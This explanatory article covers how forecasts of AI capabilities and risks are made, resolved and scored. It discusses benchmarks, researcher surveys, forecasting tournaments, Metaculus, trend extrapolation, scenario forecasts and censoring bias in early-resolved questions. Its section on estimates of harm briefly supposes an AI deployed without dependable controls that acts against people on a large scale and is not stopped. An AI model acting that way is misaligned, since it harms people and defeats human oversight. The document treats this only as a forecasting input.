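# How fast forecasts of AI capabilities and risks are checked and confirmed

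## What has to happen before a forecast about AI counts as right or wrong

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are statements, usually with a probability attached, about what AI systems will be able to do by some date or what harm they will have caused by then. Researchers collect them in surveys and tournaments, and forecasting websites collect them from anyone. How soon people learn whether a forecast was accurate depends mostly on its subject. Forecasts of test scores one year ahead are resolved on schedule, but forecasts of catastrophe hardly ever are. Many longer-term forecasts of AI abilities were resolved earlier than expected because the systems improved faster than the forecasters had thought they would.

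Before a forecast counts as right or wrong, somebody has to decide that its outcome is known and what that outcome is. This decision is called resolution, and several things have to happen first.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a forecaster is asked, "Will an AI system score 80% on test X by 31 December 2027?" Test X is an invented benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that people use to score AI systems. Real benchmarks include a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects and a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Suppose the best system scores 55% on test X today. On 20 October 2026, the forecaster considers that score and how fast scores have been rising, and puts the chance of a Yes at 60%. This is a capability forecast, a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do and when.

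Before the forecaster can do that, somebody has to write the resolution criteria, which set the conditions, source and deadline for judging the question later. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast and receive scores, compares these criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the same words differently, they are in effect forecasting different things, and one of them will probably score badly through no fault of their own. For test X, the author has to decide whether the developer's own figure counts or only an outside laboratory's, whether the system gets one attempt per task or five, and what happens if the makers of the test replace it with a new version in mid-2027. Metaculus' *Question Checklist* also distinguishes between predicting what a particular source will publish and predicting what is true. If the question is about what is true, the author should list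 other sources to fall back on.

Whether a forecast counts as right can depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) is a progress report on a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. The survey's organisers refused to count a score of 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model on a programming benchmark, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. They allowed only one attempt, reasoning that a working programmer cannot see the hidden tests and pick the attempt that passes. The highest score they had accepted by May 2025 was 70%. Epoch AI's later review of the survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, nevertheless gives 71.7% as the post-o3 starting point.

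In the invented example, a company releases a model on 20 September 2027 and announces a score of 83% on test X, from five attempts per task. An outside laboratory runs the test with one attempt per task and publishes a score of 81% on 14 October. The person in charge of the question checks this against the criteria and resolves the question Yes on 2 November. The forecaster's 60% then goes into a scoring rule, a function that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. On 2 February 2028, the test's makers discover wrong answers in their answer key, and the same model scores 79% on the corrected test.

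| Delay | What ends it | Dates for test X |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The event happens or the deadline passes | 20 October 2026 to 20 September 2027 |
| Measuring | Somebody runs the test and publishes a score | To 14 October 2027 |
| Agreeing | The person in charge accepts a score under the criteria | To 2 November 2027 |
| Correcting | Nothing ends it for certain | First error found on 2 February 2028 |

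Here the wait took eleven months, and the next two delays together took six weeks. That proportion is fairly realistic for short benchmark questions. The 2025 survey, for example, stopped taking forecasts on 20 January 2025 and had a deadline of 31 December. Its results were already public when AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to the next round, which closed on 25 January 2026.

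### Waiting for the event or the deadline

A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes as soon as it happens, but it can't resolve No until the deadline. If no system had reached 80% on test X, the question would have stayed open for another three months. Two questions in the 2025 survey were whether OpenAI would raise its own published risk ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously. Binksmith and colleagues had resolved both as Yes by May 2025, more than seven months before the deadline.

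Questions of the form "What will be the best score by 31 December?" seldom end early, because a better score may appear on the last day. This is the main reason one-year benchmark forecasts keep to their schedule. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), for example, was due to close on 31 December 2025 and resolve one day later. Metaculus warns users that such resolution dates are often only approximate.

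The wait for a Yes depends on how fast AI improves and how far away the forecast's threshold is. Much of AI progress comes from scaling, which means using more computing power, data and model size, in training or in use. Progress is often measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If a model completes half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Its figures for 2019 to 2025 show the horizon doubling about every seven months, with signs of faster growth toward the end, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute RAND. At seven months per doubling, the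 horizon slightly more than triples in a year. A forecaster who assumed slower progress may therefore get a Yes sooner than expected.

### One date or a spread of dates

The forecaster's 60% concerns a single date. Many forecasts about AI instead spread the probability over all possible dates. The same forecaster might give a 10% chance of an 80% score by the end of 2026, 60% by the end of 2027 and 85% by the end of 2029, leaving 15% for later or never. The median, the date with half the probability before it and half after, is then around October 2027.

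If the median is October 2027 and that month passes without an 80% score, the forecast has not failed, because the forecaster gave half of the probability to later dates. Each further month without the event counts somewhat against the forecast, and by 2030 it would look rather poor. The forecast can't be fully scored until the event happens, unless the question has an outer limit. For example, a Metaculus question asked when SpaceX would fly its Super Heavy booster, with a range that ended on 29 March 2022. No launch had happened by then, so the question resolved as "later than 29 March 2022", and the forecasters received their scores although the launch date was still unknown.

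A forecast that puts an event around 2035 can be settled before then only if the event happens early. A collection of settled long-range forecasts therefore over-represents cases in which progress beat expectations, because forecasts that expected progress too soon are still open. Capability forecasts that were settled early are real evidence of fast progress, but some of the pattern comes from this selection effect.

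If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, that doesn't show the forecast was right, because the forecaster also gave a 40% chance to it not happening. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out that telling a well-judged 70% from a poorly judged 60% takes outcomes on many questions.

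### Measuring, agreeing, correcting

The invented question requires a system to *score* 80%, so a system that could do so but is never tested does not count. The same limit affected a real question in the 2025 survey, about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The survey used the best measured score, which came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better, but nobody had tested them.

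*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a preprint that audits the public evidence behind AI forecasts, treats each published score as dependent on the benchmark version, the instructions and tools, the computing budget, the grader and the date, as well as on the model. The 83% and the 81% in the invented case can therefore both be accurate.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models later scored within a few points of each other in the high 80s. Forecasters can still use a saturated benchmark to settle an old question about whether a system would reach a given score, but it is of little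 use for writing new questions.

Once there is a score, somebody has to accept it. On Metaculus only the administrators can do this, and besides Yes and No they can resolve a question as Ambiguous or annul it. They choose Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, for instance because reports conflict. They annul a question when the facts are clear but the question is not, for instance because events overturned one of its assumptions. Forecasters are not scored in either case. Bosse and colleagues put the site's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They also hired an experienced forecaster to resolve 100 computer-generated questions carefully, with some help from AI, which took 13 minutes per question on average. Resolving a question is therefore quick when the evidence exists. The evidence was missing for three of the 100. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of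 the data, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the required figures.

Questions with later deadlines are more likely to become impossible to resolve. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a question tied to a media outlet that closes before the deadline. If the criteria don't include a fallback, the forecaster waits for years and never finds out whether the forecast was right.

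Vague targets cause longer arguments than missing data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, but definitions differ, and a system may meet one and miss another. One way to avoid this argument is to appoint a judge. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This makes the outcome easy to establish, but it also turns a forecast about technology partly into a forecast about one man's opinion. Metaculus advises question writers to avoid criteria that depend on a person saying particular words, yet it sometimes appoints a named person or panel to decide its most important questions. The 2025 survey also relied on one person, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures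 Project, who was in charge of its resolutions and scoring method. For that reason, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, where some of his colleagues were competing.

Even an accepted outcome can change. After Epoch AI published its review, it revised the outcome for OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so the correction doubled the error. Metaculus reserves the right to resolve a question again if the first resolution proves wrong on the information available at the time. In the invented example, the criteria determine whether the question still resolves Yes after the answer key is repaired. If they specify the test as it stood in October 2026, the 81% result stands. If they say only "test X", the administrators have to settle a dispute. Binksmith and colleagues prevented that dispute for the cybersecurity benchmark in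 their survey by specifying the 40 tasks as first published in August 2024.

### Forecasts of harm

A risk forecast is a forecast of harm from AI, or of AI reaching an ability that somebody judges dangerous. A forecast about a dangerous ability can resolve much as test X did, except that the company that built the system often does the measuring. The 2025 survey used the ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to grade the risks of its models from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework and removed the category for persuasion, so the question about persuasion ended without an outcome. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May 2025 that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would resolve Ambiguous because the new framework tracked those risks differently, but Epoch AI's final table lists it as Yes.

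Forecasts of large-scale harm are also hard to check because the wait can be so long. In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions with dates as late as 2100. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Most earned the title, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, 38, all of them short-range, had known outcomes by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The next group resolves in 2030. Skill on short-range questions may not carry over to distant and loosely defined events, as Sarma and colleagues caution, so a superforecaster's record is weaker evidence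 about 2100 than about next year.

Suppose one person gives a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. If it happens, nobody will be left to resolve the question. If it doesn't, the question will take more than seventy years to resolve, and the result will give little evidence about which forecast was better, because both people thought extinction was unlikely.

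## How forecasts of AI capabilities and risks are made

The forecaster in the invented example chose 60% after looking at one score and considering how fast scores were rising. Published forecasts usually follow a longer procedure, which affects both the number and the chance that anyone can ever check it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judgment-based forecasts, which rest on expert opinion, from model-based ones, which are calculated. The two overlap, because someone also has to use judgment to choose the numbers that go into a model.

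### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), says that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in those conferences and journals.

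The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, received three probabilities and had to say how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received three dates and had to give a probability for each. If the wording made no difference, both sets of answers would trace the same curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023:

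| Probability given to respondents | Median answer | Date given to respondents | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | In 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | In 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | In 40 years | 50% |

People in the first group gave a 50% chance at 20 years, while people in the second gave a 30% chance at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. The questions were assigned at random, so the gap comes from the wording and not from differences in expertise.

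To combine the answers into one date, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points. They then average the curves year by year and publish the year in which the average crosses 50% as the median. It was 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the 2024 round. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it often misses one of the three points. Adamczewski found a respondent who had answered 90% where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But better-fitting curves hardly changed the combined result.

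The method of averaging matters more. Suppose two people give an event 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first person lowers their estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the average only drops to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds, another way to combine the estimates, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the survey because a single answer of 0% or 100% can make the combined answer 0% or 100% too.

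The team also asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answer in 2023 was 2116, 69 years later than for every task, even though machines that could do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, which was still 56 years in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio. When Adamczewski merged the two questions and took medians instead of averages, the same 2023 answers gave 2073. The date reported as "what AI researchers expect" therefore depends partly on several decisions about how to process their answers.

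These forecasts are hard to check because respondents had to judge what would be *feasible*. For the survey's 39 narrower tasks, this means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. If a laboratory builds a laundry-folding robot, that shows the task is feasible, but if nobody builds one, the task may still have been feasible. The survey also doesn't specify who would judge the outcome or what source they would use.

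### Tournaments and panels

A survey respondent spends about 15 minutes on the questions, while the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they could read another team's reasoning before settling on their final numbers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers wanted both accurate forecasts and written arguments that would improve other people's forecasts.

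Arguing changed few participants' minds, even among the most active and with money on offer for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then he had forgotten the question. Another commenter pointed out that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The experts' final forecasts therefore come from the roughly half who stayed, who may differ from those who left.

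Paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction is difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament* reports that most of the prize money instead rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses about what other participants would forecast. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes this last method, called reciprocal scoring, as a challenge to top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. Reciprocal scoring produces a score right away, but if everyone makes the same mistake, it rewards people for making it too.

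For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the same institute uses repeated surveys instead of a long debate. Since June 2025, it has sent a panel of 339 experts a new set of questions roughly every month, and it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote down their reasons.

For many quantities, LEAP participants give low, middle and high figures. For example, the median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a 25th percentile of 9%. This means the median expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Once the real figure is known, researchers can see how far off the 18% was. With enough such questions, they can also check whether outcomes fall below the 25th percentile about a quarter of the time, as they should.

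One LEAP question is much harder to interpret. The institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030 and asked which one the panelists would judge in 2030 to be closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected, and the institute changed its text to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. These statements are very different, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives it no chance of winning the vote.

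### Open platforms

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast while a question is open. The site combines the forecasts into one figure, the community prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, sorts these from oldest to newest, and gives the forecast in position *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,600 forecasters, the latest 40 forecasts hold about 40% of the weight, so the community prediction can respond to news before everyone has updated their forecast.

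For a Yes/No question, Metaculus's community prediction is the weighted median of the forecasts, which a few extreme answers can't move much. For a date or a quantity, each forecaster enters a probability distribution, and the site takes the weighted average of these distributions. A median date can shift because forecasters changed their minds or because new forecasters joined. Grace and colleagues note that the Metaculus median date for human-level AI was 2039 in 2023 and had moved up to 2031 by 2025.

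A Metaculus forecast is easier to check than a survey answer because the resolution criteria are set before anyone forecasts. But those criteria also make a question about "general AI" narrower than what many people mean by the term.

### Extending a trend

Some forecasters start from a measurement and extend it. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The forecaster plots the logarithm against the date, fits a line and reads off where it crosses the target:

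months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current value)

METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when a LEAP round about it opened. Reaching eight hours would take log₂(8 ÷ 1.5), or about 2.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 17 months, until September 2027. At four months per doubling, it would take until February 2027.

Participants in that round expected it to take longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. However, the experts' median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, eight hours would also arrive in September 2027, so the experts' two medians are consistent only if progress slows after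 2026.

Trend forecasts are easy to check before the forecast date because forecasters can compare each new measurement with the line. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. But a fitted line does not explain why a trend should continue, and the forecast depends on how far back the fitted data go. If growth recently sped up, a line through all the data reaches a given level later than a line through only the last two years.

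### Models with several parts

Nobody publishes a score for a milestone like "AI can replace a company's programmers", so forecasters have no trend to extend. They have to connect the milestone to something measurable, and how they do this can greatly change the answer. Grace and colleagues cite models whose median dates for human-level AI range from 2052 to later than 3000.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its AI Futures Model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The hard part is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The project does this using three separate measures, which it calls anchors.

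The authors first anchored their forecast of an Automated Coder to METR's time horizon. Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and the authors doubt that any finite length does. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. To use this anchor, the authors have to guess how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder, and revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins. Each author decides how much to trust each anchor, and the model combines the results into one distribution.

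The uplift method also has a simpler version that anyone can work through by hand. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is the uplift minus 1, and this version assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the uplift in mid-2026 at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in roughly spring 2028.

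| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | 34 |
| Uplift today of 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift today of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Uplift needed of 32x | 5.0 | 25 |

Raising the target by more than half adds less than four months to the wait, but a different starting value can more than double it. The starting value is poorly known. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff put their uplift at 4x on average, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

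The doubling time is also partly a judgment. Estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo's team lengthened that to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo himself then settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt progress was slower.

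In the full model, growth in uplift isn't quite steady, and the model calculates the uplift needed (32x in the median case) rather than taking it as an input. The authors then adjust the output by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The team acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views. They mostly avoided looking at results before choosing inputs, but Eli Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he set his uplift inputs.

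Outsiders can check the model's inputs within months, as new revenue figures and staff surveys come out. The milestone itself is harder to check because it depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. The authors now also make a forecast that assumes AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows development and the milestone comes late, nobody will be able to tell whether that forecast was wrong.

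### Scenarios

A scenario is a dated story about the future. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it automates first coding and then AI research, and gives figures for quantities such as computing power and how much AI speeds up the research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the project wrote it to compare it with events, whereas defence planners write scenarios to prepare for events that may never happen and don't need them to be accurate.

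Some forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait, and then check whether events are still roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. For example, if AI reaches a level of ability 16 months after publication instead of the 12 months in the scenario, the pace multiplier is 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. The forecaster can then divide the remaining times in the scenario by 0.75 to get new dates. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%.

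A scenario gives graders something to check every few months, which is a large advantage over a single date decades away. But it is unlikely to come true in every detail, and its author usually attaches no probability to the parts, so graders can't score it as they would a set of probabilities. They also have to translate prose into measurements. For example, AI 2027 predicted that its fictional company, OpenBrain, would be safe from cybercrime gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. Real companies weren't secure against AI agents, and the authors couldn't decide how to count that. Estimates of how fast real progress is relative to the scenario also depend on which predictions the graders include and how they average them.

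### Estimates of harm

Most estimates of AI risk are direct, meaning that people are given a description of a harm and estimate its probability. In 2023, AI Impacts asked three random groups different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% when the cause was future AI advances in general, both with and without a 100-year limit, and 10% when the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so its probability can't logically be higher than that of the general version without a time limit. In the 2024 round, the median for the general version rose to 10%, according to Portfolio.

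In XPT, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's, because XPT defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, while many of the surveyed researchers may have been thinking of disempowerment.

The format of the answer may matter even more than the wording. XPT's organisers also surveyed members of the public. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because a researcher who thought the risk was tiny would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. The researchers are also more used to numbers than the public,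 but nobody seems to have tested them with the "1 in X" format.

Direct estimates can at least have a deadline only a few years away. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and saw each other's reasoning in between. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Deaths and losses can be counted, although people may argue about whether AI caused them. Someone would have to judge the damage to democracy, as with the vague targets described earlier.

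A forecaster can also break a risk into a chain of conditional steps instead of estimating it directly. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a dangerously capable AI exists by 2040. If it does, there is a 40% chance that somebody deploys it without dependable controls, then a 25% chance that it acts against people on a large scale, and then a 30% chance that nobody stops it in time. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. It is easy to forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps have already happened. The total also leaves out disasters that happen in other ways. Small errors compound, too. If every probability should have been a quarter higher (50% instead of 40%, for example), the result would be 5.9%.

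A forecast made as a chain of steps can be partly checked before its final date. If the capable AI appears in 2032, the first step is confirmed, and the risk implied by the forecaster's numbers rises from 2.4% to 3%. Observers can then look for evidence of the next step, which is someone deploying the system without dependable controls.

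## How long a forecast must wait for its answer

Breaking a forecast into steps lets observers check parts of it along the way, but they must still wait for each step to be resolved. For a question of the form "Will event E happen by date D?", the wait ends when E happens or D passes, whichever comes first.

A forecast that AI will reach some ability by the end of 2027 can be confirmed early, but it can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. A forecast that AI won't reach that ability before 2035 could be proved wrong at any time before then, but can't be confirmed until 2035. So when AI advances quickly, people who expected slow progress find out about their mistakes first, while people who expected too much by 2040 won't find out until that year.

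The length of the wait also depends on how likely the event is. If the chance of E by the deadline is *p*, the deadline is D years away and the risk is the same at every moment until then, the average wait is:

average wait = *p* × D ÷ −ln(1 − *p*)

If an event has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs, a question with a ten-year deadline takes an average of 3.9 years to resolve when the event has a 90% chance of happening by the deadline, 7.2 years when it has a 50% chance, and 9.7 years when it has a 5% chance. Questions about unlikely harms therefore tend to stay open almost until their deadline.

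Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, sorted 2,005 yes/no questions from Metaculus by when an answer could arrive. In 775 of them the answer had a scheduled date, as with an election, so they could not resolve early. Another 798 could resolve early only as Yes, and 197 only as No. The remaining 235 could resolve early either way or were unclear. Most questions about whether AI will reach some milestone by a deadline can resolve early only as Yes.

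### Why the early answers are mostly Yes

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about whether different AI milestones will happen within ten years. The forecaster gives each milestone a 50% chance, with the same chance each year if it hasn't happened yet, and is exactly right. After two years, about 13 of the milestones have happened. Anyone who looks only at the settled questions sees 13 Yes answers and no No answers, and concludes that the forecaster badly underestimated AI. After ten years, there are about 50 of each.

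Statisticians call this censoring, which means some outcomes are missing because the observer looked too soon. Censoring wouldn't matter much if the missing answers resembled the known ones, but here every No is missing, which is the selection effect mentioned earlier.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect first by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. He checked the forecaster's record at ten times, and the forecasts looked too low every time except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

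He then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, using data from August 2024. Only 35 of them had deadlines after that date, such as one asking whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions raised the share of events that happened, for any given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The shift is small, but it came from under 2% of the questions. Among settled long-range AI questions, a much larger share would have deadlines still ahead.

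Judging forecasts only by the questions that have resolved can be misleading. An early set of 41 Metaculus questions about when some AI event would happen suggests, if anything, that forecasters expected progress too soon. They had given 11 of the events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time the questions were reviewed. Their probabilities implied that about six or more of those 11 should have happened, but only four had. Eleven questions are too few to show much. Taken alone, however, the seven questions that had resolved look like strong evidence that people underestimated AI, because six of them resolved earlier than forecasters expected.

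The same mistake can make AI systems look like better forecasters than they are. Researchers often test a language model on questions whose answers they already know. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025) compare this to a time traveller from 2035 asking whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer has to be Yes, because in 2035 the traveller couldn't yet know that it was No. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, in a set limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024.

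### Correcting the record

The simplest correction is to count only questions whose deadlines have passed, whether or not they ended early. Paleka and colleagues recommend an equivalent rule for testing AI forecasters, which is to include a question only if every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test. Lehmann notes that Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for early answers.

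The drawback of this rule is the long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which nobody can grade until 2038. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast chance of a quake above magnitude 6.7 was under 10%. A grader can't simply count this as a miss, because the forecasts also covered many areas where no such quake has happened yet.

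Graders can check forecasts before the deadline by estimating how many events should have happened so far if the forecasts are right. If the earthquake risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over 30 years means a 3.8% chance over the first 11. The grader can calculate this chance for every area, add up the results and compare the total with the number of areas that have had a large quake. In the invented set of 100 AI questions, the same method gives 13 expected events after two years, which matches the number that happened.

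The assumption that an event is equally likely every year is often a poor one for AI. A forecaster who extrapolates from a steady doubling time may give a milestone almost no chance next year and a good chance in year four. Lehmann therefore prefers to ask forecasters at the start how likely the event is in each year. Graders can then compare events with the forecaster's own numbers at any time, without guessing how the forecaster spread the probability across the years.

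### Forecasters who prefer an early answer

Censoring makes forecasters look too cautious, but *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, found that people tend to overestimate the chance of a Yes. Hoga and Lehmann think the wait for an answer may be partly responsible. Metaculus awards points as soon as a question resolves, so forecasters who give a high probability may collect points early, while those who give a low one have to wait for the deadline.

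Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, including a 40% chance that it happens a year before the deadline. She values points that arrive a year sooner 20% more. If she is scored by the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, the answer that serves her best is:

(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20) ÷ (1 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 63%

The more impatient a forecaster is, the more she gains by exaggerating the chance of an event that could resolve a question early. To test whether forecasters do this, Hoga and Lehmann compared how 202 active Metaculus users forecast questions that resolve on a scheduled date and questions that could resolve Yes early. They included only questions whose answers had to be known by August 2024, so leaving out unresolved questions could not bias the results. When users gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the events on scheduled questions happened, compared with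 17.1% on questions that could resolve early. On the questions that could resolve early, events that happened 70% of the time had an average forecast of about 79%. The difference between the two kinds of question remained after the researchers adjusted for topic.

The cause may be a tendency to overestimate change rather than impatience, since questions that can end early usually ask whether something will change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts are too low when Metaculus asks whether an event will *not* happen, and they doubt that a mental bias would reverse with the wording. But someone who overestimates the chance of change would also underestimate the chance of no change, so this test doesn't separate the two explanations. Very few of the forecasts were about AI, and half covered less than four months. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger effect over longer periods, which they couldn't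 measure because most of those questions were still open.

The preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to hold back the reward until then, even if the answer is obvious sooner. This removes the advantage of an early Yes but makes all forecasters wait longer for their scores.

### What two years of waiting can show

An unresolved question can still provide some evidence about who is forecasting well. Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 4 years, and forecaster B gives it a 50% chance within 19. Each assumes the yearly chance stays constant until the milestone arrives, which works out to about 15.9% a year for A and 3.6% for B.

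A gave a 71% probability to two years passing without the milestone, and B gave it 93%. If that happens, the ratio of these probabilities favours B by about 1.3 to 1, and an observer who began with equal trust in both would then put 57% on B.

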